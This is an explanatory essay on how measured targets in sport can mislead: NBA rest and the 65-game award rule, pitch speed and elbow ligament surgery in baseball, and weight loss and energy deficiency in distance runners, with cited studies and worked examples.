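Teramoto, Cross and colleagues (2016), in *Game Injuries in Relation to Game Schedules in the National Basketball Association*, studied an overlapping period and found that back-to-back games alone were not associated with a higher injury rate. Back-to-backs helped predict injuries when combined with away games. Selection matters here too, because coaches play only those they think are fit enough on the second night.

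Rest seems to help performance in the next game. Nakamura-Sakai, Forastiere and Macdonald (2024), in *Estimating the age-conditioned average treatment effects curves*, used data on 827 players to compare games on consecutive nights with games after at least one day off. Rested players had better net ratings (points scored minus points allowed per 100 possessions), and most of the gain came in defence, including more steals.

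Studies have found little sign that this freshness lasts until the playoffs. Pradhan and Miller matched 92 players who had rested during the regular season with 92 similar players who had not. The rested players' efficiency ratings fell by 1.8 points on average in the playoffs and the others' by 2.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the rested players had typically sat out only about two games, so the study tested only a small amount of rest. A smaller study led by Wilson Belk also found no benefit, but it had only 27 matched pairs. The analyst Philip Maymin objected in Inside Science's *Resting Healthy NBA Players During the Season May Not Help Them* (2017) that the researchers considered only players who reached the playoffs. A star who never rested and tore a ligament in February would not appear in the data, although load management is meant to prevent such injuries.

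### The 65-game rule

The Player Participation Policy, which took effect in 2023-24, limits when teams may rest stars, defined as anyone chosen for an All-Star team or an All-NBA team (the season's 15 best players) in the previous three seasons. That covered 50 players on 25 teams in the first year, according to theScore's *NBA approves stricter new resting policy*. Fines start at $100,000, rise to $250,000 and then grow by $1 million for each further violation. "This is ultimately about the fans," Silver said, according to Eurohoops' *NBA confirms new rules on resting players*.

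A second rule, which the league negotiated with the players' union, applies to the players themselves. To be eligible for most major awards, a player must appear in at least 65 games. He must play at least 20 minutes in 63 of them and at least 15 in the other two, presumably so that very brief appearances don't count. The awards affect pay. Front Office Sports' *Cunningham, Edwards Out of NBA Season Awards Due to 65-Game Rule* (2026) reports that an All-NBA place would let Jalen Duren of the Detroit Pistons sign for about $49 million more. The rule therefore gave players strong reasons to increase their games played, which teams had tried to keep down.

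Participation rose in the first season. Stars played 85 percent of their games in 2023-24, compared with about 75 percent over the three previous full seasons, according to the Yahoo Sports article. The article also gives an average of 65 games, up from 60 a year earlier, but 65 games is only 79 percent of a season, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Its most striking examples were players who had missed many games the year before, such as Kevin Durant, who went from 47 games to 75. Some of them would have played more without any rule. Most of the gain came in the first half of the season, before several stars got hurt.

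Giannis Antetokounmpo of the Milwaukee Bucks is an example of how the 65-game rule might do harm. In March 2024 he had a sore Achilles tendon, had played 59 games and was in contention for the Most Valuable Player award. He missed one game for the tendon and two for a hamstring in the same leg, then strained his calf without contact in April and was expected to miss the start of the playoffs. The rule may have encouraged him to play while sore, but he had almost certainly passed 65 games by April, and nobody outside the team knows what he would have done without the rule.

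The dispute escalated in 2025-26, when LeBron James, Stephen Curry and Antetokounmpo all fell short of the required number of games. Cade Cunningham of the Pistons had a collapsed lung in March. The union, which had agreed to the rule, now called it an "arbitrary and overly rigid quota" and wanted the league to abolish it or add an exception for significant injuries, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Players like Cunningham should have award eligibility, NBPA says*. The rule already had an exception for players who reached 62 games before a season-ending injury, but it did not cover Cunningham.

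Cunningham finished with 63 games and Luka Dončić of the Los Angeles Lakers with 64, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Eligibility rules spark NBA awards controversy*. Dončić had missed two games for the birth of his daughter. Both appealed under a clause for extraordinary circumstances, and on April 16, 2026 the league and the union declared them eligible. Anthony Edwards of the Minnesota Timberwolves, who played 60 games, lost his appeal, as Front Office Sports reported in *NBA Bends 65-Game Awards Rule for Dončić, Cunningham* (2026).

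Silver insists that the rule is working. He said that in the three years before it, almost a third of All-NBA players had missed more than 20 percent of their games. A fall in that figure would prove little, because the 65-game cut-off is 79 percent of a season and keeps nearly all such players off the All-NBA teams even if nobody plays an extra game. A better test would compare the number of players who finish on 65 or 66 games with the number on 63 or 64, before and after the rule. A cluster just above the cut-off would suggest that players are aiming for 65 games.

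It is unknown whether the rules have caused more injuries. The evidence since 2023-24 consists mostly of individual cases, and the number of injured stars varies from year to year anyway. The rule remained in force in 2026-27, and by late November nine stars were already at risk of falling short of its requirement (Amico, 2026, *Anthony Edwards, Ja Morant, Kawhi Leonard among nine NBA stars in danger*).

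About a quarter of the league's players had been out injured within the first month of that season, Hay-Lemétais (2026) reports in *Pour Adam Silver, la saison NBA de 82 matchs reste la ligne rouge*. Silver said he was open to shortening games from 48 minutes to 40, but not to playing fewer of them. He conceded that stars might still play the same 30 minutes in a shorter game. He also argued that a shorter season was not the obvious remedy, because more injuries happen early in the season than late. Some earlier research also found this pattern, but *Epidemiology and injury trends in the National Basketball Association*, which covers 2017 to 2021, found most injuries from mid-season onward. Hay-Lemétais suspects the main obstacle to a shorter season is the league's new television contract, worth $76 billion over eleven years.

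### What could settle the question

A randomized trial would remove the confounding. Before the season, each team's staff would list the games in which they would be willing to rest each player. Researchers would then randomly assign each player to rest in those games or to play in them unless he was hurt. They would compare players by assigned group, even if coaches didn't follow the assignments, and would count diagnosed injuries instead of missed games. They would have to follow players through the playoffs and preferably for several years, since Popovich's claim was about careers. The league would need to suspend its fines and the 65-game rule for participants, or teams would again have a reason to hide rest days.

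Nakamura-Sakai and colleagues call such a trial ideal but infeasible in an NBA season because of cost and practical difficulty. It would also need many players. If 20 percent of regular players suffer a serious injury each season and rest would cut that to 15 percent, a trial would need about 900 players in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 150 players a year, that would take 12 seasons. If rest halved the risk, about 200 in each group would be enough, and the trial would take less than three seasons. A trial of realistic length could therefore test the large benefit that some coaches believe in, but it would probably miss a modest one.

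The league could run an easier experiment with its own schedule. It could choose teams at random to play fewer games on consecutive nights, much as the Norwegian football researchers assigned whole teams. Analysts would count injuries among everyone on the roster, including rested players. With only 30 teams, this would also take several seasons, and it would test the effect of a crowded schedule, not whether coaches should rest particular stars.

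## Pitch speed, pitch movement and elbow injuries in baseball

Baseball clubs push pitchers to increase the speed and movement of their pitches, which does help win games. A batter has less time to react to a faster pitch and more trouble hitting one that moves sharply, so pitchers with more speed and movement tend to get more outs. Speed and movement are therefore valid proxies for a pitcher's results, but throwing this way strains the elbow, and no measurement of the ball records that strain.

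### How speed and movement became targets

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, introduced pitch tracking in 2008. Analysts use the data to build models that grade a pitch only on its stuff (speed, spin and movement), regardless of what the batter did with it. Stuff+ is a well-known example. Location+ grades where the pitcher puts the ball, and Pitching+ combines the two.

Clubs have good reason to track pitch speed and spin. In *Pitch-Tracking Metrics as a Predictor of Future Shoulder and Elbow Injuries* (2024), Oeding, Boos and colleagues point out that traditional statistics such as earned run average (earned runs allowed per nine innings) are volatile. Speed and spin are steadier and more under the pitcher's control. They are also easier to train, because a pitcher can throw, read the measurements, change his grip and throw again.

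According to the league's summary of its injury research, *MLB releases report on injuries to pitchers* (2024), clubs value pitches with higher stuff grades, so pitchers work to reach particular figures. Many do this in the off-season at private pitching laboratories. The average four-seam fastball, the standard straight fastball, sped up from 91.3 mph in 2008 to 94.2 mph in 2024, according to the Associated Press's *MLB study*. Curveballs and changeups gained almost 4 mph each.

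High-school pitchers are throwing harder too. theScore's *MLB pitching-injury study knows the causes, but solutions may be elusive* reports that five pitchers reached 95 mph at one national showcase for high-school prospects in 2014, and 36 did in 2024. A college coach complained to the league's researchers that earned run average is now the last thing on a recruit's profile, after speed, spin rate and vertical movement. A youth coach described players who learn to pitch in bursts of three innings at full effort. In the first ten rounds of the 2024 draft, clubs picked 35 players who had already had elbow ligament surgery, compared with four in 2005.

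### The ligament and the operation

The ulnar collateral ligament (UCL) is a small band of tissue on the inner side of the elbow. When a pitcher whips his arm forward, the forearm lags behind the upper arm, and the ligament resists the turning force that pulls the inner side of the joint open. *Mechanisms of ulnar collateral ligament injury in baseball* puts this force at up to 64 newton-metres, more than the ligament can withstand alone. The ligament survives most pitches because muscles and bone carry part of the load. Training strengthens the muscles, but a surgeon quoted in the MLB report said it doesn't necessarily strengthen the ligament.

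A torn elbow ligament used to end pitchers' careers. In 1974 the surgeon Frank Jobe replaced the ligament in the elbow of Tommy John, a Los Angeles Dodgers pitcher. John won 164 more games and pitched until 1989, according to UAB Medicine's *UAB researcher identifies pitches linked to MLB injuries*. He died in 2026, and the headline of FanGraphs' *Tommy John (1943-2026)* (2026) describes him as a crafty left-hander and the first patient to have what is now called Tommy John surgery. About a quarter of major-league pitchers had undergone it by 2015, and the share has since reached 35 percent.

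Elbow ligament surgery works well, though less well than its reputation suggests. The review *Management of Ulnar Collateral Ligament Injuries of the Elbow* reports that 80 to 97 percent of major-league pitchers return to play, but only 67 to 87 percent return to their earlier level. In one recent study, pitchers were out for an average of 558 days, and only 4 percent were back within a year. Those who return tend to pitch fewer innings and throw slower fastballs.

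### What the league's report found

In December 2024 MLB published a study of pitcher injuries that it had begun in the fall of 2023. Its researchers interviewed more than 200 people, including former pitchers, surgeons, coaches, club officials and biomechanists. Most blamed the pursuit of speed and better stuff, and maximum effort in training and games. They did not agree that the pitch clock, which limits the time between pitches, was to blame, and the league found no evidence that it was.

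Glenn Fleisig, a biomechanist who advises MLB on injury research, welcomed the consensus but added, "The survey does not prove what the issues are." Two hundred people who work in the same sport and read the same research can make the same mistake. Fleisig recalled that a decade earlier the main suspected cause had been overuse, meaning too many pitches from childhood onward.

The report also included injury counts. A club that puts an injured pitcher on the injured list can give his roster place to another player, but the pitcher must stay out for a minimum number of days.

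| Measure | Earlier figure | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchers' placements on the injured list | 212 (2005) | 485 |
| Days on the list, all injuries | 13,666 (2005) | 32,257 |
| Days on the list, elbow injuries | 3,940 (2005) | 12,185 |
| Days on the list, shoulder injuries | 2,634 (2005) | 5,445 |
| Placements from spring training through opening day | 61 (2017) | 112 |
| Placements during the rest of the season | 303 (2017) | 352 |
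| Tommy John surgeries, major and minor leagues | 104 (2010) | 281 |

Pitchers' placements on the injured list and the days they spent on it both more than doubled from 2005 to 2024, but the average placement lasted about as long, 64 days in 2005 and 67 in 2024.

These counts are an imperfect proxy for injury. Oeding and colleagues describe the injured list as a tool for managing rosters more than a medical record, and its rules have changed. The minimum stay for pitchers was 10 days from 2017 to 2021 and 15 days before and after. Clubs lose less by listing a pitcher with a mildly sore arm when the minimum is short, so the return to 15 days in 2022 probably lowered the count without making any elbow healthier. This complicates the gradual decline in placements during the season since 2021, which people in the sport have taken as a hopeful sign. The change doesn't affect the comparison of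 2005 with 2024, since the minimum was 15 days in both years. But clubs now use more than 30 pitchers each in a season, so more pitchers can get hurt.

Spring injuries rose over the same years, and TSN's *There's no easy answers for slowing down rising level of pitching injuries* reports that over 40 percent of injured list placements for elbow injuries from 2010 to 2024 came in March or April. The favoured explanation is that pitchers now spend the winter adding speed and developing new pitches, then arrive at camp with tired arms and throw hard to impress the coaches. This is plausible, but the way the injured list works may exaggerate the spring peak. The list doesn't operate in the off-season, so a pitcher who tears an elbow ligament in August and is still recovering goes back on it the following spring. Unless analysts remove such cases, the same injury can be counted in both summer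 and spring.

Surgery counts depend less on roster rules. Tommy John operations across the major and minor leagues peaked at 314 in 2020 and fell to 281 in 2024, while fastballs kept getting faster. One surgeon told the league that speed and injuries had risen in complete parallel, which fits the past two decades as a whole much better than the past four years.

### Pitchers who had surgery and pitchers who did not

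Studies of individual pitchers give better evidence than two trends that rise together. *Pitch-Specific Advanced Analytic and Pitch-Tracking Risk Factors for Ulnar Collateral Ligament Injuries* (2025) compared 115 major-league pitchers who had a first ligament operation between 2018 and 2023 with 230 who had not. The researchers matched the two groups by season, age, position, throwing hand and number of pitches. The surgery group had thrown faster fastballs, sliders and changeups, and their sliders had spun more. Overall pitch movement did not differ between the groups. Because the groups were matched by number of pitches, the study can't show whether throwing more pitches is dangerous.

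Stuff+ was only weakly linked to injury, since it differed clearly between the groups only for the changeup. Injured pitchers had better Location+ and Pitching+ grades for three types of pitch. Accuracy shouldn't strain an elbow, so something else may explain some of this gap. For instance, clubs may keep good pitchers in demanding roles, or may be more willing to pay for their surgery and long recovery.

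A 2025 study from the University of Alabama at Birmingham compared 132 pitchers who had surgery between 2017 and 2024 with league averages. Each extra mile per hour was associated with 30 percent higher odds of surgery for the sinker, a fastball that drops, and 11 percent higher odds for the curveball. An extra 100 revolutions per minute on the four-seam fastball was associated with 20 percent higher odds, and an extra inch of sideways movement on the cutter, a fastball that breaks late, with 36 percent higher odds.

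As with the workload ratio, these percentages depend on the size of the unit, so they can't be used to rank the risks. They are also relative changes. The comparison group numbered 6,001, so it must include many pitchers once for each season. If so, about 2.2 percent of pitcher-seasons led to surgery, and an extra mile per hour on the sinker would raise that to about 2.8 percent.

Oeding and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on more than 65 variables to forecast injuries from the previous season's data. Of their 3,808 pitcher-years, 606 (15.9 percent) preceded a placement on the injured list for a shoulder or elbow injury. The most important variables were pitch speed, the share of pitches that were sliders, and the spin and sideways movement of the fastball. The model also predicted an especially high risk for pitchers who averaged over 95 mph and threw many sliders.

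The model was 84 percent accurate, which the researchers call excellent, but predicting no injuries at all would have been equally accurate. Its c-statistic was 0.66 (0.60 to 0.71), similar to those of the injury models from other sports. Pitchers who later got hurt averaged 93.6 mph on their fastballs, and the others averaged 93.1 mph. If speeds follow a bell curve in both groups, ranking pitchers by fastball speed alone gives a c-statistic of only about 0.56. Most of the injuries were strains and inflammations, and only 37 were recorded as injuries to the ligament.

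Speed stands out in all three studies, but the studies are not fully independent. They cover the same league in overlapping years, so many of the same injured pitchers probably appear in each. Their findings on spin and movement conflict.

Laboratory measurements help explain why speed might matter. *Pitch Types and Their Influence on Elbow Varus Torque and Spin Rate* (2025) recorded 31 professional pitchers with motion-capture cameras and calculated the torque, or turning force, at the elbow.

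| Pitch | Average speed (mph) | Elbow torque (newton-metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastball | 90 | 90.1 |
| Slider | 81 | 87.7 |
| Curveball | 75 | 87.5 |
| Changeup | 81 | 81.3 |

The fastball puts the most torque on the elbow, but the slider and curveball come within 3 percent of it at much lower speeds. Major-league pitchers cut their fastballs from 60 percent of pitches to 48 percent between 2008 and 2024, which probably did little to reduce the load on their elbows unless they threw changeups instead. The study found no significant link between spin rate and torque. Spin could still matter, because cameras measure the total torque at the joint and can't show how much falls on the ligament. Some surgeons suspect that the hard grip and forearm twisting needed for modern pitches contribute to elbow injuries.

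Pitch speed probably causes some ligament injuries. The force on a pitcher's elbow rises when he throws harder, and pitchers who throw harder have surgery more often. The size of the effect is much less certain, because researchers cannot randomly assign pitchers to throw harder for years.

### Fewer pitches, thrown harder

Baseball responded to the overuse research by limiting how much pitchers throw. MLB and USA Baseball, the sport's national governing body, published Pitch Smart, a set of guidelines for young players, and professional clubs also cut pitches and innings. Under published recommendations, a child of 11 or 12 should throw at most 85 pitches in a day and rest for four days after throwing 66 or more.

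A pitch count measures how many times a pitcher throws but not how hard. A pitcher who expects to leave after 75 pitches has no reason to save energy for the hundredth. MLB's report describes a growing consensus that conservative treatment may increase the danger by encouraging full effort on every pitch. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a full-effort pitch does three times as much damage to the ligament as an easier one. A starter who throws 100 pitches, 20 of them at full effort, accumulates 20 × 3 + 80 = 140 units of damage. If a limit of 75 leads him to throw every pitch at full effort, he accumulates 75 × 3 = 225. With these pitch counts, the limit backfires whenever a full-effort pitch does more than about 1.5 times the damage of an easier one.

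Pitchers seem to hold back less than they used to. Sports Illustrated's *MLB Internal Report Suggests New Pitching Rules to Curtail Injuries* reports that the standard deviation of four-seam fastball speed fell from 1.18 mph in 2017 to 1.09 in 2024, with a low of 1.04 in the shortened 2020 season, when outings were shorter still. Sports Illustrated's *Pitching Longevity Has Officially Hit an All-Time Low* (2026) reports that the average fastball was 2.0 mph faster in the ninth inning than in the first in 2011, and 0.6 mph faster in 2026. The inning comparison is weaker than it looks because specialist relievers throw most ninth innings, so it partly compares different pitchers.

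Relief pitchers throw hard for an inning or two, so they offer a partial test of the theory that effort causes injuries. Dillon, Mastroianni and colleagues (2026), in *Injury and Economic Burden of Shoulder and Elbow Injuries*, counted 27.4 days on the injured list per 1,000 pitches for relievers and 15.3 for starters, which fits the theory. But at those rates a starter who throws 2,500 pitches in a season would lose about 38 days and a reliever who throws 1,000 would lose about 27, so relievers lose more days per pitch but fewer per season. Some relievers are also former starters who had already injured their arms, which may explain part of their higher rate.

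*Pitch-Tracking Risk Factors and Warning Signs for Ulnar Collateral Ligament Injuries* (2026) compared 78 surgery patients with 156 matched controls and found that the injured pitchers' fastball speeds varied more within a single outing. If steady full effort is the danger, their speeds should have varied less. Their average speed also fell over the last five outings before they went on the injured list. Variation may reflect either deliberate pacing or a failing elbow. A club could use tracking data to protect a pitcher by watching for a drop in speed, but he would then have a reason to throw harder to hide it.

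This evidence does not show that children would be safer without pitch limits. Oeding and colleagues found no link between workload and injury in major-league pitchers, but they warn against applying this to youth pitchers, in whom other studies have found a link. Their result may also reflect survivorship, since a pitcher has to stay healthy to throw many innings. Limits for children can still fail when a child plays for a school, a recreational league and a travelling team at once, because each team can obey its own limit while no one tracks the total.

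### Why pitchers and clubs accept the risk

Pitchers know about the danger. Jameson Taillon of the Chicago Cubs, who has had elbow surgery twice, told theScore that pitchers are right to chase speed because it gets them jobs. Ross Stripling tore his elbow ligament in 2014 while throwing his first slider to a hitter. He still thinks the risk was worth taking, because most pitchers come back from surgery and can still throw the new pitch.

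The choice makes most sense for players on the margin. Suppose a prospect has a 10 percent chance of reaching the major leagues if he trains as before. Chasing speed raises this to 25 percent, but it also raises his risk of surgery from 10 percent to 30 percent. If a quarter of the operations end a pitcher's hopes, which is within the range the review reports, his chances are

- without the extra speed: 0.10 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.25) = 9.8 percent
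- with the extra speed: 0.25 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.25) = 23.1 percent

A prospect should try to throw harder even though it triples his risk of surgery. But the 30 clubs carry only 13 pitchers each for most of the season, so there are 390 places however hard anyone throws. If every prospect makes the same choice, the average chance of winning a place is no better than before, and more of them need surgery. Advice to individual pitchers is therefore unlikely to work. Ron Darling, who was never on the injured list in 13 major-league seasons, said he would try to throw harder too if he played today.

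Clubs bear part of the cost. Dillon and colleagues estimate that pitchers' shoulder and elbow injuries cost $3.33 billion in lost salary between 2015 and 2025, adjusted for inflation, including $1.29 billion for ligament injuries. The total is about $10 million per club per season. It covers only the pay of absent pitchers, so it leaves out the games a club loses without its ace and the careers that end in the minor leagues, where 240 of the 281 operations in 2024 took place.

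A club can still reasonably accept this. An unnamed executive told the league that most pitchers are interchangeable and fighting to stay on a roster, and that their efforts to impress coaches are bad for their long-term health. When one of them gets hurt, the club calls up another. Clubs and pitchers therefore have different targets, since clubs want outs this season from whoever can supply them, while each pitcher wants a long career.

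### Less strain at the same speed

Pitchers might avoid some of the trade-off between speed and elbow strain by throwing differently. Engineers at the University of Waterloo built a digital skeleton with muscles and ligaments and used it to search for pitching motions that balance the two. The university's *Modelling aims to save pitchers from common elbow injury* (2026) reports that a high arm angle and a torso tilted away from the throwing arm put the most demand on the elbow ligament. A simulated pitcher with an upright delivery could reach 93 mph with less strain than one with a more extreme technique.

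In University of Waterloo's *Throwing smarter, not softer*, the delivery with the least strain was also the slowest, and it resembled that of Tyler Rogers, a reliever who throws almost underhand. No one has yet shown in real pitchers that changing a delivery this way prevents injuries. Evidence from real pitchers on arm angle is also mixed. The surgery patients in the 2025 matched study released several pitches closer to the middle of the body, which would fit a higher arm, but Oeding and colleagues suspect that a lower arm angle explains why sideways movement was associated with injury in their data.

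Even if the mechanics are right, clubs would still pay for speed. A pitcher who learned to throw 93 mph with less strain could stay at that speed and keep the safety margin, or he could give it up to reach 95. A prospect competing for a place would be tempted to throw harder.

### Changing the rules

MLB's report recommends rules that make durable pitchers more valuable and short bursts of effort less so. The report also says that strikeouts, short starts and a constant turnover of pitchers make games less attractive to fans, so the league could welcome a rule that kept starters on the mound longer even if it prevented no injuries.

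From 2021 the league tried a "double hook" in the independent Atlantic League. A team that removed its starting pitcher also lost its designated hitter, the player who bats in the pitcher's place. ESPN's *MLB tweaking 'double-hook DH' rules trial in Atlantic League* reports that officials softened the rule after one season, letting a team keep its hitter if the starter finished five innings. In 2024 the league floated a six-inning minimum for starters, with exceptions for injury, allowing a certain number of runs, or reaching 100 pitches. Commissioner Rob Manfred rejected it as "too blunt an instrument". Coaches doubted that pitchers could adapt quickly, and a pitcher who kept throwing at full effort for six innings would be worse off than before.

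Another change reduces the pressure on young players to produce numbers all year. *Major League Baseball announces new Amateur Recovery Period* (2025) describes a winter ban on clubs scouting amateurs or collecting data on them. In its first year, the ban ran from mid-October to mid-January for high-school players and began a month later for college players. MLB Trade Rumors' *MLB Orders Winter Scouting Moratorium For Draft Eligible Players* (2025) cites research in which pitchers who took no off-season rest were five times as likely to need surgery. Pitchers who skip this rest probably also throw more in total, so the lack of rest may not explain the whole difference. Players can still train during the ban, and private laboratories can still measure them.

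For 2026, the league allowed starters in three developmental leagues to return to a game if they had thrown at least 25 pitches in the inning they left, according to *Here are the new rules coming to the Minors this season* (2026). The rule lets a pitcher skip the end of a long inning and pitch the next one. It may also make a hard 25-pitch inning less of a setback for the club.

In July 2026 starters averaged 5.03 innings, the fewest in any month on record. In labour negotiations that August, MLB proposed that clubs set their rosters once a week, with exceptions such as injuries, and send a player to the minor leagues at most four times a season instead of five. This would make it harder for clubs to replace tired relievers with fresh ones, and the league hopes starters would then pitch longer. But *MLB's latest CBA proposal aims to create more roster stability* reports that the league also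 offered clubs a fourteenth pitcher, which works against that aim, and that the whole package depends on a salary cap. The proposal would change the injured list's minimum stay for pitchers to two full weeks, so injured-list counts would shift again.

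## Body weight as a performance target in distance running

Distance runners who pursue a lower body weight can become slower as well as ill if they eat too little for their training. Pitchers who throw harder, by contrast, usually get more outs, even if they injure an elbow later. Of the cases in sport, body weight is the one in which pursuing a measured target seems to lower performance most directly. The evidence comes mostly from small groups of athletes, though, and the longer studies only observed how they ate.

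### Why fast runners tend to be light

Runners have to carry their own weight, so physiologists usually divide a runner's maximum oxygen uptake by body mass. If two runners have the same absolute uptake, the lighter one has the higher score and will probably win. Coaches therefore have some physiological basis for linking weight to speed.

The link between body composition and performance is weaker than many coaches assume. In *Best practice recommendations for body composition considerations in sport*, Mathisen, Ackland and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 studies that followed athletes over time or tried to change their body composition. Athletes with more body fat tended to be slower in long endurance events, but training and previous results predicted performance at least as well, and usually better. Across sports, gaining muscle improved performance more consistently than having little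 fat did. They found no body composition cut-off that marked an advantage, and body composition hardly helped to identify future talent.

Elite runners are light partly because people with a light build are more likely to succeed at distance running. Years of high mileage also make runners both lean and fast. Runners who became ill while trying to lose weight may have left the sport and so be missing from comparisons of champions.

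A simple model shows how far this can mislead a coach. Let *T* be the training a runner has absorbed and *L* her lightness, both measured in standard deviations from the average runner, and let speed be

*S* = 0.6*T* + 0.1*L*

Suppose training *T* and lightness *L* have a correlation of 0.5, because runners who train more are usually lighter. Across the whole field, a runner who is one standard deviation lighter is faster on average by 0.1 from lightness and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from training, or 0.4 in total. But a runner who becomes one standard deviation lighter without changing her training gains only 0.1. If eating less also reduces her absorbed training by a quarter of a standard deviation, she loses 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and ends up 0.05 slower. Three quarters of the apparent benefit in this invented example comes from training, which a diet can't supply.

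This is a causal failure, since changing the runner's weight doesn't change most of what made the light runners fast. It also becomes an extremal failure if she keeps losing weight until her body no longer recovers from training.

Early improvements in performance can hide the harm done by losing weight. Oxygen uptake or power per kilogram rises whenever body mass falls by a larger proportion than uptake or power does, so the score can improve while the athlete gets weaker. *Beyond Menstrual Dysfunction*, by Ihalainen, Mikkonen and colleagues (2024), describes an elite cyclist whose periods were absent or irregular for more than four years. She reached her best power relative to body mass during those years, but her best absolute power after she had gained weight and her periods had become regular. A coach who cared only about steep climbs could read this case as support for staying light,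 and a few such good seasons may persuade other athletes to try it.

### What happens when too little energy is left

Food has to cover the energy cost of training and everything else the body does, including repairing tissue, maintaining bone and running the reproductive system. Sports physicians call what is left for those other functions energy availability:

energy availability = (energy eaten − energy used in exercise) / fat-free mass

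Researchers divide by fat-free mass, which is everything in the body except fat, so they can compare people of different sizes. Energy availability can fall because an athlete diets, or because she trains more without eating more to match. She may not notice, and her weight may not change much.

When energy is short, the body cuts back on functions it can postpone, such as reproduction and growth. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, sends weaker hormonal signals to the pituitary gland, which then stimulates the ovaries less. The ovaries produce less oestrogen and progesterone, and periods become irregular or stop. In one survey of elite runners, 23 of 36 reported having lost their periods. Levels of thyroid hormone and the growth factor IGF-1 can also fall.

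Oestrogen helps to preserve bone, so the hormonal changes cause the body to build less new bone and, in more severe cases, to break down more of the old. Over months or years bone density can fall, and the repeated impact of running can then cause stress fractures. Underfuelled athletes also store less glycogen, the carbohydrate that muscles use in hard exercise, and build muscle protein more slowly. They recover less between sessions and lose training days to illness or injury.

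Researchers have tested the early steps much better than the later ones. In laboratory experiments, Anne Loucks and others had sedentary women exercise for five days at different levels of energy availability. Hormones and chemical markers of bone formation changed at all but the highest level. But the experiments can't show how much bone an athlete loses over several seasons, and evidence on illness is weaker still. Some surveys link low energy availability to more reported illness, but one found a slightly stronger link with depression, and athletes often have both problems.

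### How performance changed

In *Ovarian suppression impairs sport performance in junior elite female swimmers* (2014), Vanheest and colleagues followed ten swimmers aged 15 to 17 for a 12-week season. They measured hormones, diet and 400-metre speed every two weeks. Five swimmers had normal cycles, and five had suppressed ovarian hormones and ate less relative to their training. By week 12, the swimmers with normal cycles were 8.2 percent faster than at the start, and those with suppressed hormones were 9.8 percent slower. For a swimmer who began at 4 minutes 40 seconds, these changes would mean finishing about 21 seconds sooner or about 30 seconds later.

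All five swimmers with normal cycles improved, and all five with suppressed hormones got slower. Chance alone would produce a split this clean about once in 250 times. Other explanations remain, because the researchers didn't assign the swimmers' diets. Stress or exhaustion could have both suppressed a swimmer's hormones and slowed her down. Changes of 8 to 10 percent are also surprisingly large for swimmers at this level, so differences in training before the tests may have exaggerated them.

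The five underfuelled swimmers were no lighter for their height than the others, so a coach who judged them by weight would not have identified them.

The other studies that Ihalainen's team collected point mostly the same way:

| Athletes | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 runners aged 16 to 22 | Followed over time | Only runners with regular periods improved. Those without periods ran less and lost more days to injury. |
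| 16 trained runners | Followed through a block of hard training | Seven were still running worse after two weeks of recovery. Their energy availability and oestrogen had fallen. |
| 30 elite endurance athletes | Compared once | Those with regular periods had 11 percent stronger knee muscles and 7 percent shorter reaction times. Those without periods were lighter and more efficient on a bicycle. |
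| 16 runners | Compared once | Treadmill performance did not differ between runners with and without periods. |

The results for the runners who ran less and got hurt more are especially hard to interpret, because injuries alone could explain why they didn't improve. Ihalainen and colleagues say the research can't yet link hormonal disruption directly to worse performance. Short experiments don't settle the matter either. Reina, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Short‐Term, Severe Low Energy Availability With Varying Protein Content*, still describe the effect on exercise performance as unclear. Their randomized trial gave 19 active adults three diets for five days each, far shorter than the season in which the swimmers got slower.

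### The IOC's syndrome and its critics

In 2014 an International Olympic Committee panel introduced the term relative energy deficiency in sport (now REDs) for the combined effects of underfuelling. It extended an older diagnosis, the female athlete triad, which covers low energy availability, menstrual disturbance and poor bone health. The latest version, *2023 International Olympic Committee's (IOC) consensus statement on Relative Energy Deficiency* (Mountjoy, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023), defines REDs as impaired physical or psychological functioning resulting from prolonged or severe low energy availability, in men as well as women.

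The panel separates "problematic" low energy availability from an "adaptable" kind, which is usually brief and has mild, quickly reversible effects. It accepts that experts can sometimes plan such a period safely, but warns that underfuelling can at first bring faster times and a coach's approval, which makes the danger harder for an athlete to recognize. Estimates of how many female athletes show signs of low energy availability or REDs range from 23 to 79.5 percent, mainly because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

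About 62 percent of the roughly 178 studies published since the panel's 2018 statement were cross-sectional, examining athletes at a single point in time. Jeukendrup, Areta and colleagues think the panel draws too much from such research in *Does Relative Energy Deficiency in Sport (REDs) Syndrome Exist?* (2024). They found 440 papers on energy availability and exercise. About 40 percent were reviews or commentaries, and fewer than a tenth of the rest were randomized trials. Most of the empirical studies lasted less than a week, and only 29 percent involved athletes.

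Nobody can measure energy availability accurately outside a laboratory, partly because people don't record everything they eat. In one study of female footballers, six players seemed to have low energy availability, but only one did after the researchers corrected for this. Doctors therefore have to diagnose REDs from symptoms such as fatigue, missed periods and low mood, after ruling out other causes. Jeukendrup's team objects that this is circular, because doctors attribute any symptoms they can't otherwise explain to underfuelling. They prefer to treat low energy availability as one of several stresses that add up, along with hard training, poor sleep, infection and anxiety.

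The IOC authors argued in a 2025 reply letter, *Yes: Relative Energy Deficiency in Sport (REDs) Does Exist!*, that a large body of cross-sectional research can eventually establish a cause, as it did for smoking and lung cancer. Areta, Jeukendrup and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Empirical Support for Relative Energy Deficiency in Sport (REDs) Syndrome*, called this a false analogy because researchers can count cigarettes and identify a tumour. They are right that REDs is harder to measure. But lung cancer also has other causes, so fatigue having many causes doesn't rule out underfuelling as one of them.

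Feeding athletes more and seeing which symptoms go away would be a better test. The IOC panel knows of one such randomized trial, which lasted 12 months. Periods returned in some women, but the extra food didn't slow bone loss, and 57 percent of participants dropped out.

The critique is strongest against the long list of symptoms that the IOC panel now includes. It is much weaker against the older core of the theory, since Jeukendrup's team accepts that the laboratory experiments showed low energy availability disrupting hormones and bone markers in women. The Female Athlete Triad Coalition kept to that narrower model in *2025 Update to the Female Athlete Triad Coalition Consensus Statement Part 1* (2025). REDs also remains in use, and the scoping review *Application of relative energy deficiency in sport (REDs) guidelines* examines how people apply its guidelines.

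The dispute also makes little difference to whether coaches should set weight targets. A coach who keeps pressing a runner to lose weight may cause her to eat too little, sleep badly and dread training, so both theories predict harm. In one experiment on monkeys, social stress combined with diet and exercise disrupted menstrual cycles much more than social stress alone or diet and exercise alone.

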